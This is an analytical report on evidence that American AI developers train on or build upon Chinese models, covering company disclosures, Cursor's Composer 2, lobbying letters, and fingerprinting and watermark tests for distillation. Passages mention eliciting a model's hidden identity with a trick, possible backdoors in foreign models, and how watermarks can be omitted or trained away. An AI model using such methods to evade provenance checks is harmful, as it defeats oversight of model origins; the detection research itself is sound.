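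Nvidia has since used a wider range of teacher models. OpenAI released an open-weight reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Nvidia used it to write about seven million mathematical solutions for Nemotron-Math-v2, a dataset it published that December with the first Nemotron 3 model. For examples of software repair, it still used a Chinese model, Qwen3-Coder. This suggests that Nvidia had used Chinese teachers largely because they were the strongest models whose reasoning it could freely collect. The 100% figure from the summer of 2025 therefore should not be applied to later Nemotron models.

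### Microsoft, Arcee and others

Microsoft trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small mathematics model from April 2025, on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. In the model card, Microsoft says the aim was to distill knowledge from R1. It sampled eight solutions to each of more than a million problems and kept only those it could verify as correct, which left about 30 billion tokens.

Microsoft's researchers also tested the model after each stage of training, which allows a rough estimate of R1's contribution. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the starting model solved 10% of the problems. After two rounds of training on R1's solutions, it solved about 43%. Training on pairs of right and wrong solutions then raised its score to 50%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 57.5%. About 33 of the 47.5 points gained, or 70%, came during the training on R1's solutions.

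The 70% figure depends on the order of the stages. Reinforcement learning on the untrained starting model might have achieved some of the same gain by itself, or almost none. The figure also comes from one competition and one very small model, so it isn't a reliable estimate for Inkling, which had a much stronger starting point and far more reinforcement learning.

Arcee, a smaller American developer, used more of the teacher model's output than most. In January 2025 it released two models trained on the scores that DeepSeek-V3 gives to possible next tokens, collected over more than a billion tokens of text for one model and more than five billion for the other. This is close to the 2015 distillation method, and Arcee could do it because DeepSeek's weights are open. For the larger model, Arcee had to convert between DeepSeek's vocabulary and the student's, which it called "tokenizer surgery",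 so a determined developer can work around differing vocabularies.

In early 2025, ServiceNow, a business software company, published a dataset with well over a million answers from a 32-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's R1 family. This is weaker evidence about ServiceNow's own models, because a company can publish such data without training a product on it. Developers who download such a dataset can train on Chinese outputs without running a Chinese model themselves.

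Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was distilling several outside models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, while training a model code-named Avocado. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people and gave no amounts, so its report is weaker evidence than Microsoft's or Nvidia's description of its own work. The report also falls outside the ministry's September claim, which concerned what companies disclose.

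### Universities and nonprofits

Some of the fullest accounts come from work done outside companies, so they are not evidence for a claim about American firms. University researchers and colleagues from industry built the OpenThoughts 3 dataset, using Alibaba's QwQ-32B to generate the answers. They compared possible teacher models and found that training on QwQ's answers worked better than training on DeepSeek-R1's, although R1 itself scored higher on most tests.

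The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, used the outputs of Chinese models to train Olmo 3 in 2025. It took answers to the same prompts from a large Qwen3 model and a tiny one, and trained Olmo to prefer the large model's answers. Olmo learns from the difference between the two sets of answers rather than simply copying them, so even the bad answers are useful.

These projects matter to the dispute mainly because companies use what they publish. A US startup that trains on OpenThoughts 3 has trained on the outputs of an Alibaba model, even if it doesn't mention Alibaba.

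### What the closed laboratories leave out

In model documentation from 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI describe their training data in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material, and data from users and contractors. Anthropic and xAI also list data generated internally, and Google lists synthetic data. These categories do not show which other developers' models, if any, generated some of the training data.

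A company that describes its training data as "generated internally" may have used another developer's model to write it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* lists "internally generated data, including synthetic data" and does not mention other developers' models, although the company used Kimi K2.5 for Inkling. A company that downloads Kimi and runs it in its own data center can call the output internally generated without saying anything false.

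Secrecy about training methods is not evidence that the laboratories used Chinese models as teachers either, because they would keep their methods secret for commercial reasons in any case. They also have strong models of their own, which removes one common motive for training on another developer's outputs. They could still have a reason to do so, since a weaker model can be a good teacher. The four companies' documents neither support nor contradict the ministry's claim.

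### How far disclosure can go

The disclosures are good evidence that American companies have distilled Chinese models. An American company has little to gain from falsely saying it trained on outputs from DeepSeek or Moonshot models, particularly while Washington is treating Chinese AI as a threat. Readers can also check some of Nvidia's claims themselves by downloading its datasets and examining the answers.

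These reports are enough to support the September claim in its Chinese wording, which is about the amount of distilling, not the number of models. Nvidia's 25.7 million answers and Microsoft's 30 billion tokens are large amounts. Inkling is evidence that distillation took place, but not of how much, because Thinking Machines published no amount.

The July claim that "many" US companies train on Chinese outputs is harder to establish. Company documents show clear cases at Thinking Machines, Nvidia, Microsoft and Arcee, which include two of the largest companies in the world. ServiceNow's dataset and the report about Meta are weaker evidence. There are probably more cases, since the practice is cheap and hard to see from outside. But the known cases are a poor basis for estimating how many. They come mostly from developers that release weights or datasets, and these developers tend to explain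 their methods and have a reason to prefer open-weight teachers. Companies that publish nothing could distill Chinese models more often or less often.

The documents also do not usually show how much of a student model's ability comes from its teacher. Example counts and compute figures measure only the amount of training. Microsoft's scores for each training stage come closer, but they cannot show how much of the improvement the model could have achieved without R1.

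The inherited ability is also hard to call Chinese because OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek's R1 is the teacher in most of the large American cases. If the accusation is right, Nvidia and Microsoft may have acquired through R1 some ability that began in an American model. Their documents could not reveal this, because a developer that downloads a teacher model generally does not know everything it was trained on.

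## US products built on Chinese models, and the companies that defend them

American companies also put Chinese models into their products. Some run a model as it is, and others train it further and sell the result under a new name. Both uses come up in arguments about distillation, though neither requires training a model on another model's outputs.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The best-documented case is Composer 2, a programming model that Cursor launched in March 2026. Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, makes a popular program for writing code with AI. It advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

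A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours, VentureBeat reported. Cursor's program sends each request to a remote server that runs the model. Fynn intercepted this traffic and found the model's internal name, kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast, in plain text. The letters "rl" presumably stand for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly blocked it again.

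The name was already strong evidence, since a company has little reason to label its own work with another developer's brand. Cursor then confirmed that it had used Kimi, and co-founder Aman Sanger said that leaving Kimi out of the launch post had been a mistake. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting firm, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

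Cursor soon published its method in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026). The team took Kimi K2.5's weights and continued training them on a large body of text, mostly code, then did a short stage of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. Finally, it used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming jobs inside a copy of Cursor's software and earned rewards for good solutions.

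This is further training of a base model, not distillation. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model learned from its own attempts. The team did not say who or what wrote the examples for the short fine-tuning stage, so that stage may have used some answers from another model.

One small step in building Composer 2 was distillation even in the strict 2015 sense. Cursor added layers that predict several tokens ahead, which lets the main model check a batch of predictions instead of generating one token at a time. Cursor trained those layers to match the probabilities of the main model, which was by then a modified Kimi. But the layers only make Composer 2 faster, so this would be a poor example of an American company learning from a Chinese model.

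Composer 2 began with everything Kimi K2.5 had learned, and how much Cursor added is hard to determine. Its vice president for developer education, Lee Robinson, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor would then have spent about three times as much compute as Moonshot, whose share it presumably had to estimate. The scores give another view:

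| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by its developer | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work and ran in the same software it used for training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, the gain is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which Kimi score is right. Cursor's team called the two models similar on that test. So three quarters of the compute did not necessarily produce three quarters of the ability, and a network that started from random weights would have needed far more training to reach even Kimi's scores.

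Cursor also had few alternatives when it chose a base model. The candidates its team named were Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 from the Beijing company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V3.2, all Chinese. VentureBeat attributed this to gaps in what American companies offered. Meta had delayed its largest Llama 4 model indefinitely, and Google's open Gemma 3 models stopped at 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion for Kimi.

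Cursor named Kimi openly after that. Rush thanked the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on the company's site. On its *Composer* page for the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor says it started again from the same Kimi weights and attributes 85% of the compute to its own training. If the estimate of the base model's compute did not change, Cursor used nearly twice as much compute for its own training as it had for Composer 2.

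The rocket company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. The two companies have been training a much larger model from scratch, which would end the dependence on Moonshot's weights but could introduce distillation. Cursor wrote that the new model would draw on "our combined data". If that data includes Composer's outputs, the new model will be trained on the outputs of a model built on Kimi.

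### SWE-1.5 and other cases

Cognition, another American maker of programming tools, released its model SWE-1.5 in the autumn of 2025. The company said only that it had chosen "a strong open-source model as the base". Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* (2025) gives reasons to suspect that the base was a GLM model from Z.ai. A developer had reportedly used a trick to get SWE-1.5 to output that it was a GLM model, and a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures thought the model looked like a customized GLM 4.6.

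A model's description of itself is weak evidence, and Z.ai's reaction is somewhat stronger. ThePrint's *How much of Silicon Valley is built on Chinese AI?*, a column by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion, reported that Z.ai "seemed to confirm" the suspicion in a post about the value of open-source contributions. But Z.ai gains prestige from the story and may have known no more than anyone else. Cognition did not immediately answer Thorbecke's questions. A GLM base is therefore likely but unconfirmed, though Cognition's own words establish that it trained an existing model further.

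Cursor's first Composer model drew similar speculation in 2025. An investor saw its reasoning switch to Chinese, and developers noticed that it split words into tokens the way DeepSeek's models do. A model could reason in Chinese because it was built on a Chinese model's weights or because it was trained on a Chinese model's answers, so reasoning in Chinese doesn't show which of these a company did.

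Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen for a customer service agent that combines 13 models, because Qwen was good, fast and cheap. Answering customers with Qwen is ordinary use, and would fit China's claim only if Airbnb also used Qwen's answers as training data, which nobody has reported.

### Downloads, derivatives and traffic

Figures for the wider market come mainly from two sources. The ATOM Project, an American coalition that campaigns for open models, counts activity on Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covered about 1,500 of the main open models. OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to many models, publishes data on its traffic.

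| Measure | What it counts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM downloads | Cumulative downloads, worldwide | Chinese models passed American ones by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026 |
| ATOM derivatives | New fine-tunes and adaptations of open models | Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026 |
| OpenRouter traffic | Tokens that US companies sent through the service | Chinese models' share rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 46% in mid-2026 |

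The download count does not separate American users from others, and it does not measure how much a model is used. A company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, or run automated tests that download the same files every night. The count also does not distinguish between people who want to use the model in a product, train it further, train another model on its outputs, or briefly try it.

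Sequoia cites the 69% figure for derivatives. Thorbecke, using the project's earlier data, reported that Qwen accounted for over 40% of new language models on Hugging Face in late 2025 and Meta's Llama for 15%. Derivatives are better evidence of serious interest than downloads, because someone has at least modified the model. But the count includes only published models, so it would omit Composer 2, whose weights Cursor has not released.

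More importantly for the ministry's claim, derivative counts record whose weights a model was built from, so they can miss distillation altogether. Thinking Machines trained Inkling's weights from scratch, so Inkling would not normally count as a derivative of Kimi even though it learned from Kimi's text. Nvidia built its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models on Qwen weights and trained them on DeepSeek's answers. A count by base model would list them under Qwen and leave out DeepSeek. A high share for Qwen is evidence that developers worldwide build on Chinese weights, but it can't be used to estimate how many train on Chinese outputs.

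The OpenRouter figures are second-hand. The 46% comes from Sina's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026), a polemical article whose title translates as "Nearly 200 US companies beg Trump on their knees". *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026), published the same week by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, put the share at nearly 60%. Neither article explains what period its figure covers or how it defines a US company, so either could account for the difference.

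OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. The data excludes requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and everything that companies run on their own machines. Because the data counts tokens, a few programming agents running all day can outweigh thousands of people asking short questions.

Sina reported, however, that OpenRouter's total traffic quadrupled over the same period. If that also holds for its American business customers, their use of Chinese models grew about fortyfold, while their use of all other models still more than doubled. Chinese models would then account for more than half of the growth in those customers' traffic. OpenRouter's share figures don't show whether customers used the answers for tasks such as fixing a website or saved them to train a model.

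### The letter from nearly 200 startups

In July the ministry cited American startups that want to keep access to Chinese models. It was almost certainly referring to a letter that the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group, sent to the administration on 22 July on behalf of almost 200 companies. These included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy software company Proton, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*.

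The Chinese translation that Sina printed lists Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the addressees, with copies to the president, the vice president and the national cyber director. The association asked them to reject a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. It argued that a ban would raise American startups' costs and entrench the largest US developers without stopping the models from spreading elsewhere.

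The association set out five principles for federal policy:

- Developers should stay free to publish weights unless the government can show that publication itself adds a serious risk that narrower measures cannot handle.
- Access to existing open models should continue, with stronger safeguards for exceptional capabilities, very large hosted models and sensitive uses.
- Government, national security and critical infrastructure systems may need stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary's companies develop or control. Ordinary commercial use on American machines should not trigger them by itself.
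- Policy should prevent model theft, credential fraud and large-scale extraction without consent, while protecting authorized training and legitimate research.
- Every control should have a stated aim, a way to measure it and a date for review.

The founders gave cost as a main reason. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, said a ban on Chinese open-weight models would finish hundreds of companies at once and force the rest to pay Anthropic. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same warning. The association also cited a survey of Y Combinator founders in which almost half ran most of their live workload on open-weight models. That figure includes American open models, and these founders are more likely than established companies to need cheap models.

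Many American startups want continued access, and they said so publicly before the ministry did. The letter therefore supports the ministry's policy request, but it is not evidence for the ministry's claim about distillation. The association described companies that customize models and run them on their own systems, and gave no example of a member training a separate model on a Chinese model's answers, though some members may well do that. The letter's fourth principle is closer to Washington's position than to Beijing's on the American accusation against Moonshot, because it asks the government to stop extraction without consent.

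### What the large companies defended

The ministry also said that large US multinationals regard distillation as widespread. This fits the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), published three days earlier, on 24 July, which called distillation "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation". Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories on the first day. The copy Microsoft later hosted has about 270, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

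The signatories opposed "premature restrictions on open models" in general and did not mention China. They distinguished ordinary distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they thought the law should address. Xinhua reported both halves of the argument on 25 July, but two days later the ministry repeated only the first. Its summary was accurate but incomplete. The companies had not defended what Washington accused Moonshot of doing.

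Several signatories have trained on Chinese models' outputs, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Arcee. Cognition also signed, as did Fireworks AI, which earns money by hosting open models. OpenAI's signature is more surprising because the company forbids customers to distill its models. It was able to sign because the text does not rule out such bans.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and defended Chinese models in particular. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that he said excellent open-source models deserve to be used, and that his first post on X shared the open letter in opposition to a possible ban. Nvidia profits when more people run models themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) pointed out that, unlike Google and Amazon, the businesses and regional clouds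 that run open models have no chip programs of their own, so they have more reason to buy from Nvidia.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful. He told journalists on 23 July that OpenAI believes in access and that "having more models is a good thing", but did not directly oppose a ban. His remarks run against OpenAI's immediate interest, since it would gain customers if cheap Chinese models disappeared, but they committed the company to very little.

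Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the sharpest criticism of bans on distillation. He found it ironic that AI developers claim the right to train on public data and then "impose restrictive terms on distillation" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Nadella was concerned about Microsoft's business customers. He argued that they pay for AI and also give up know-how when they correct a model's mistakes, according to Fortune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises that AI labs are stealing their* (2026).

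Nadella published the essay on 12 July, according to PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how*. That was ten days before Kratsios accused Moonshot, so the essay cannot be a reply to the accusation. The Decoder's *Nadella calls out AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic for banning distillation* says these bans are aimed mainly at Chinese companies, but Nadella's passage does not mention China. His argument does help the ministry on one point, because he is a leading American executive who also thinks that the owners of closed models apply one rule to other people's work and another to their own.

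Microsoft has commercial reasons to hold this view, since it sells software that runs on other companies' models and would benefit from looser terms. Willison noted that Microsoft also advertised MAI-Thinking-1, released in June, as trained without distilling third-party models. A year earlier, it had openly distilled DeepSeek-R1 to train Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Both choices are lawful, but the change suggests that some business customers now care where a model's abilities came from.

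### The case against reliance

Two days after the ministry's July statement, Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick about the same products and drew the opposite conclusion. Cotton (2026) described American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models as a security risk. He named Airbnb's chatbot and Cursor's programming agent, and said Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for one of its products. He was most concerned about Cursor because defense contractors use it to write military software.

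His first technical reason, for which he cited the consulting firm Booz Allen, was that Chinese models produce worse and more vulnerable code for American users. His second was that they could contain backdoors, hidden behavior set off by a secret trigger, and that inspection offers limited assurance against these. He asked for a ban on the use of Chinese models by all federal contractors, tighter chip export controls and support for American open models. He did not ask for a ban on private use, and the association had accepted stricter rules for government systems, so his proposal conflicts less with the startups' letter than its tone suggests.

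Cotton also cited an estimate that nearly 80% of US startups build applications on Chinese models. If the estimate counts any use at all, it is consistent with Sequoia's impression that most American AI startups have Chinese weights somewhere in their systems. It would be a large overstatement if it meant that 80% of startups depend on Chinese models. Cotton did not mention distillation by Chinese or American companies.

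On 29 April, two House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, opened an investigation of Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could give the Chinese government data they collect from the two firms. That risk depends on who runs the model. Moonshot said that Cursor uses its Kimi model through Fireworks, so Moonshot would not ordinarily receive Cursor's data. The model could still contain a backdoor, wherever it runs.

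The chairmen were milder three months later, in a letter to the delivery company DoorDash on 31 July. They acknowledged that Chinese models can be capable, cheaper and easier to customize, and called for better American alternatives, according to excerpts in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). That August, Democratic senators blamed the administration, arguing in a U.S. Senate letter on access to AI models (2026) that its unpredictable treatment of American models was giving companies more reason to choose Chinese ones.

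The chairmen in the House investigation chose Composer 2 partly because American companies had accused Moonshot of distilling their models. If that is true of Kimi K2.5, Cursor's customers may be using some ability that came from an American model. Sequoia describes the same indirect transfer and calls it a problem for American developers, who may lawfully learn from Kimi but not from Claude or GPT, whose owners forbid it. A ban on Chinese models would end this indirect access, and developers would still be forbidden to learn directly from Claude or GPT.

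## Tests for one model's traces in another

Most of the evidence so far comes from what American developers chose to publish, and Cursor's use of Kimi came out only because a model's internal name leaked. A closed laboratory that publishes little and leaks nothing would escape notice. Researchers have therefore examined models directly for traces of other models. They use the term "model fingerprint" for a measurement of a model's weights or behavior that is used to judge how closely it resembles other models.

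*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the networking company Cisco and the AI firm VAIL, applied two fingerprints to Nvidia's Nemotron models. It examined whether the models built on Alibaba's Qwen still resemble Qwen after Nvidia has trained them further and released them under its own name. Nemotron suits this question because Nvidia documents which models it built on Qwen's weights, which on those of Meta's Llama and which on its own.

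### Two fingerprints of Nvidia's Nemotron models

Cisco's fingerprinting software compares two models by computing five measures from their weights and averaging them into a similarity score. The score leaves out the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because many unrelated models share one. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives the example of StableLM and Pythia, which have the same tokenizer although neither model's weights derive from the other's.

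VAIL's fingerprint compares models by their behavior. VAIL runs the same fixed text through every model and records the scores each one gives to possible next tokens. From each model's scores, it builds a linear approximation of that model and keeps the sizes of the approximation's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Two models whose eigenvalues have similar sizes get a similarity close to 1. The method doesn't need the models' weights, but it needs the token scores, which closed services usually withhold.

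The researchers then identified each Nemotron model's nearest neighbors, which were the 100 most similar models in VAIL's catalog of 1,159 and the 15 most similar in Cisco's catalog of 184, or about 8% of each catalog. They calculated "enrichment" by dividing Qwen's share of the neighbors by its share of the whole catalog. A value of 1 means that Qwen models are equally common in both.

For example, VAIL's catalog has 27 Nemotron models built on Qwen weights. On average, 28.1% of their neighbors are Qwen models. Qwen makes up 14.9% of the catalog, so the enrichment is 28.1 / 14.9, or 1.89.

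| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share by behavior (catalog: 14.9%) | Enrichment | Qwen share by weights (catalog: 12.0%) | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 28.1% (27 models) | 1.89 | 20.9% (22 models) | 1.74 |
| Nvidia's own weights | 20.4% (10 models) | 1.37 | 11.9% (9 models) | 0.99 |
| Llama weights | 3.9% (9 models) | 0.26 | 0.0% (6 models) | 0.00 |
| All of these | 21.7% (46 models) | 1.46 | 15.3% (37 models) | 1.27 |

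The 95% confidence intervals for the models built on Qwen are 1.53 to 2.24 by behavior and 1.46 to 2.02 by weights, both clearly above 1. For all Nemotron models together, they are 1.15 to 1.76 by behavior and 0.99 to 1.56 by weights, and the interval by weights just includes 1. These intervals may be too narrow, because several of the models are close variants of one another.

Google's and Meta's models served as a comparison, since neither family has any documented Qwen weights. When models were compared by behavior, Google's had the expected share of Qwen neighbors (enrichment 1.00) and Meta's had far less (0.15). When they were compared by weights, the figures were 0.81 for Google and 0.30 for Meta. Qwen's prevalence in the catalogs therefore can't explain the Nemotron result. But Chang and colleagues caution that the lack of documented Qwen weights doesn't prove these families are independent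 of Qwen.

The researchers also tested the order of the three groups. If the fingerprints track lineage, models built on Qwen should have the most Qwen neighbors, followed by Nvidia's own models and then the Llama group. They shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times and counted how often this produced an ordering at least as strong as the real one. One shuffle did so for behavior (p = 0.00002) and none did for weights (p = 0.00001).

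This is good evidence that a group of models keeps traces of its base model after further training, but it is much less useful for judging a single model. Among the 27 Nemotron models built on Qwen, the share of behavioral neighbors that were Qwen models ranged from zero to 54%, so the test would have missed at least one model that Nvidia openly documents as built on Qwen.

### Could training on Qwen's outputs explain the gap?

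The models built on Nvidia's own weights matter most for the Chinese claim. Their share of Qwen neighbors matches chance when models are compared by weights, but is about a third higher than chance when they are compared by behavior. Distillation should produce this pattern, because a student model that learns from Qwen's text would behave more like Qwen without inheriting its weights. Nvidia has also disclosed that it used Qwen models to write training data for some of its own models.

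Chang and colleagues mention this explanation but do not adopt it. The gap could also come from differences between the models in the two catalogs or between the ways the two fingerprints work. It could be chance, because the behavioral figure averages only ten models, whose shares run from 1% to 38%, and four of them are versions of Nemotron Nano 2. The researchers give no confidence interval for this group, and their ordering test does not measure whether the group is above the catalog rate.

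The Llama group gives another reason for caution. It includes Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5, for which Nvidia assembled 25.7 million answers written by Chinese models, over a million of them by Qwen3. If training on Qwen's outputs reliably made a model behave like Qwen, this model should have many Qwen neighbors. But Qwen models make up at most 18% of the neighbors of any model in the group, and 3.9% on average. The test isn't clean, because DeepSeek wrote most of the answers and the study did not count DeepSeek neighbors. Still, the result suggests that a model's starting weights affect this fingerprint more than its later training data does, so a low Qwen share does not prove that a developer did not distill Qwen.

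A better comparison would separate the Nvidia-built models that were trained on Qwen's output from those that were not, and report each model's share. The study was not designed for that. Cisco's definition of lineage covers formal distillation and weights passed from one model to another, but excludes training on synthetic data, which most of the dispute is about.

### Marks planted in the teacher's text

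Results are firmer when researchers train the student themselves, because they know whether distillation took place. Some of these experiments first watermark the teacher's text. In a common version, the software that runs the teacher uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose a "green" list from the vocabulary, then makes the teacher slightly more likely to pick a token from that list. The list changes at every step, so readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can count how many tokens come from the green lists.

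A student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's bias. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had Llama 2 write about 100,000 instructions and answers, then trained copies of the original Llama on them, varying the watermarked share from 0 to 100%. When they could see the student's probabilities, they could detect the watermark's traces with a p-value below 0.00001 if 5% of the training text was watermarked. When they could see only what the student wrote, they needed about 10%. Neither test required a record of which texts the student had learned from. With such a record, 1% was enough.

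The strength of such tests comes from counting many tokens. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a simple upper limit on the p-value:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of places in the text where the examiner checks the student's choice, g is the share of those choices that are green, and γ is the share expected by chance. If half of all tokens are green and the student picks green 52% of the time, then with 1,000 checks p is exp(−0.8), or about 0.45, which is no evidence. With 10,000 checks, p is exp(−8), or about 0.0003.

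The count must exclude repeated or copied phrases, though. When Sander and colleagues tested student models that had seen no marked text, the p-values averaged 0.42 to 0.46, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give. Without these exclusions, the text-only test gave such models p-values below 10⁻³⁰. An examiner who omitted them could therefore accuse a developer wrongly but with great confidence.

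The watermarks also survive in reasoning models. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 write solutions to mathematics problems, watermarked by one of three methods, including the SynthID method used in Google's Gemini. For each method, they trained a small Qwen model on about 2,000 to 2,400 solutions, and the watermark was detectable in all three trained models. With the strongest scoring method, the p-value for their own watermark was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The three models learned about as much as one trained on unwatermarked solutions.

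Xu and colleagues chose which tokens to favor by estimating their effect on a future student. At equal teacher accuracy, their method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary green-list method. It worked on mathematics, dialogue and code, and on students from a different family than the model used for the estimate. But a stronger mark somewhat lowers the teacher's quality, and the signal fades as the share of unmarked text in the student's training data grows. Further training also weakens the signal. In the 2024 experiment, a second round of training on human-written text raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence.

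*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes student models that acquired a detectable pattern in the form of their answers and in their choice of solution method, even though they received only scores from a teacher model and none of its text. Using a model only to grade another's work may not count as distillation on a strict definition, but it can evidently pass on more than a judgement of good and bad.

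Watermarks will help American companies first. Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (14 August 2026) that future Claude models will carry a version of SynthID. It gave compliance with the EU AI Act as the reason and did not mention distillation. The mark is sparse in code and factual text, where the model has few equally good words to choose from. Kimi K3 came out before the announcement, so the new watermark cannot show whether it was trained on Claude's outputs.

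Watermarking is harder for the makers of open-weight models. The usual methods add the watermark while the software chooses each token, so an American developer who downloads Kimi and runs it with its own software can leave the watermark out. Moonshot would have to train the watermark into the weights before releasing them. Sander and colleagues note that researchers have shown this can be done. A developer could then try to remove the watermark with further training.

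### Tests that need no planted mark

Other researchers test for distillation from models whose text was not marked. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the student model's loss on text from several possible teachers. The loss is lower when the student can predict the text better. The paper compares these losses with those of an earlier version of the same model, from before the suspected distillation.

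Comparing a student with its earlier version helps because some text is easier for any model to predict. Suppose that a student has a loss of 0.9 on DeepSeek's text and 0.7 on Llama's, and that its earlier version's losses were 1.4 and 0.8. The student predicts Llama's text better, but training lowered its loss by 0.5 on DeepSeek's text and only 0.1 on Llama's, which points to DeepSeek.

The researchers distilled small models from three teachers, generally with about 1,000 examples each, and kept the 19 students that improved. With their method, they identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. When they used the student's loss alone, without the earlier version, they never correctly identified two of the three teachers. They also used the method to identify DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models known to have learned from it.

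Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder. The researchers set a threshold for how far the best candidate must be ahead of the next, and checked for false alarms by removing the true teacher from the list:

| Students | True teacher detected | Wrong model named after removing the true teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 19 trained by the researchers, threshold set using the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
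| The same 19, threshold set without the teacher in question | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| 7 public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

All six missed students in the first two rows had learned from a Llama teacher that does not write out its reasoning. The five false alarms are more worrying, because someone investigating a real case may have no known students of the suspected teacher to use in setting the threshold. The figures also cover only students that had learned from some teacher, so they do not measure how often the test would flag a model whose developer had not distilled anything.

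The method depends heavily on the teacher's written reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the public models. This makes Chinese open-weight teachers, which show their reasoning, easier to detect than closed American ones.

The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, also tried the method on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. The two highest-ranked candidates were Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ. This appears to support the commerce ministry's claim, but Rawat and colleagues consider the result highly uncertain, for good reasons. They had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older and very different model. OpenAI's own o1 is also a plausible teacher, but the method underrates it because OpenAI hides its original reasoning. If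 DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ were trained on o1's outputs, all of these models could look alike even if OpenAI never used a Chinese one.

There is some evidence of that common ancestry. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use characters outside the basic English set unusually often, and student models trained on o1's text do too. Rawat and colleagues measured this by replacing those characters with plain codes and seeing how much less predictable the text became. Loss, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose by 0.057 to 0.073 for four students distilled from o1, by at most 0.037 for the comparison models, and by 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers treat this as a clue, not proof, because three of Google's Gemma models, used as comparisons, also had small but statistically significant increases.

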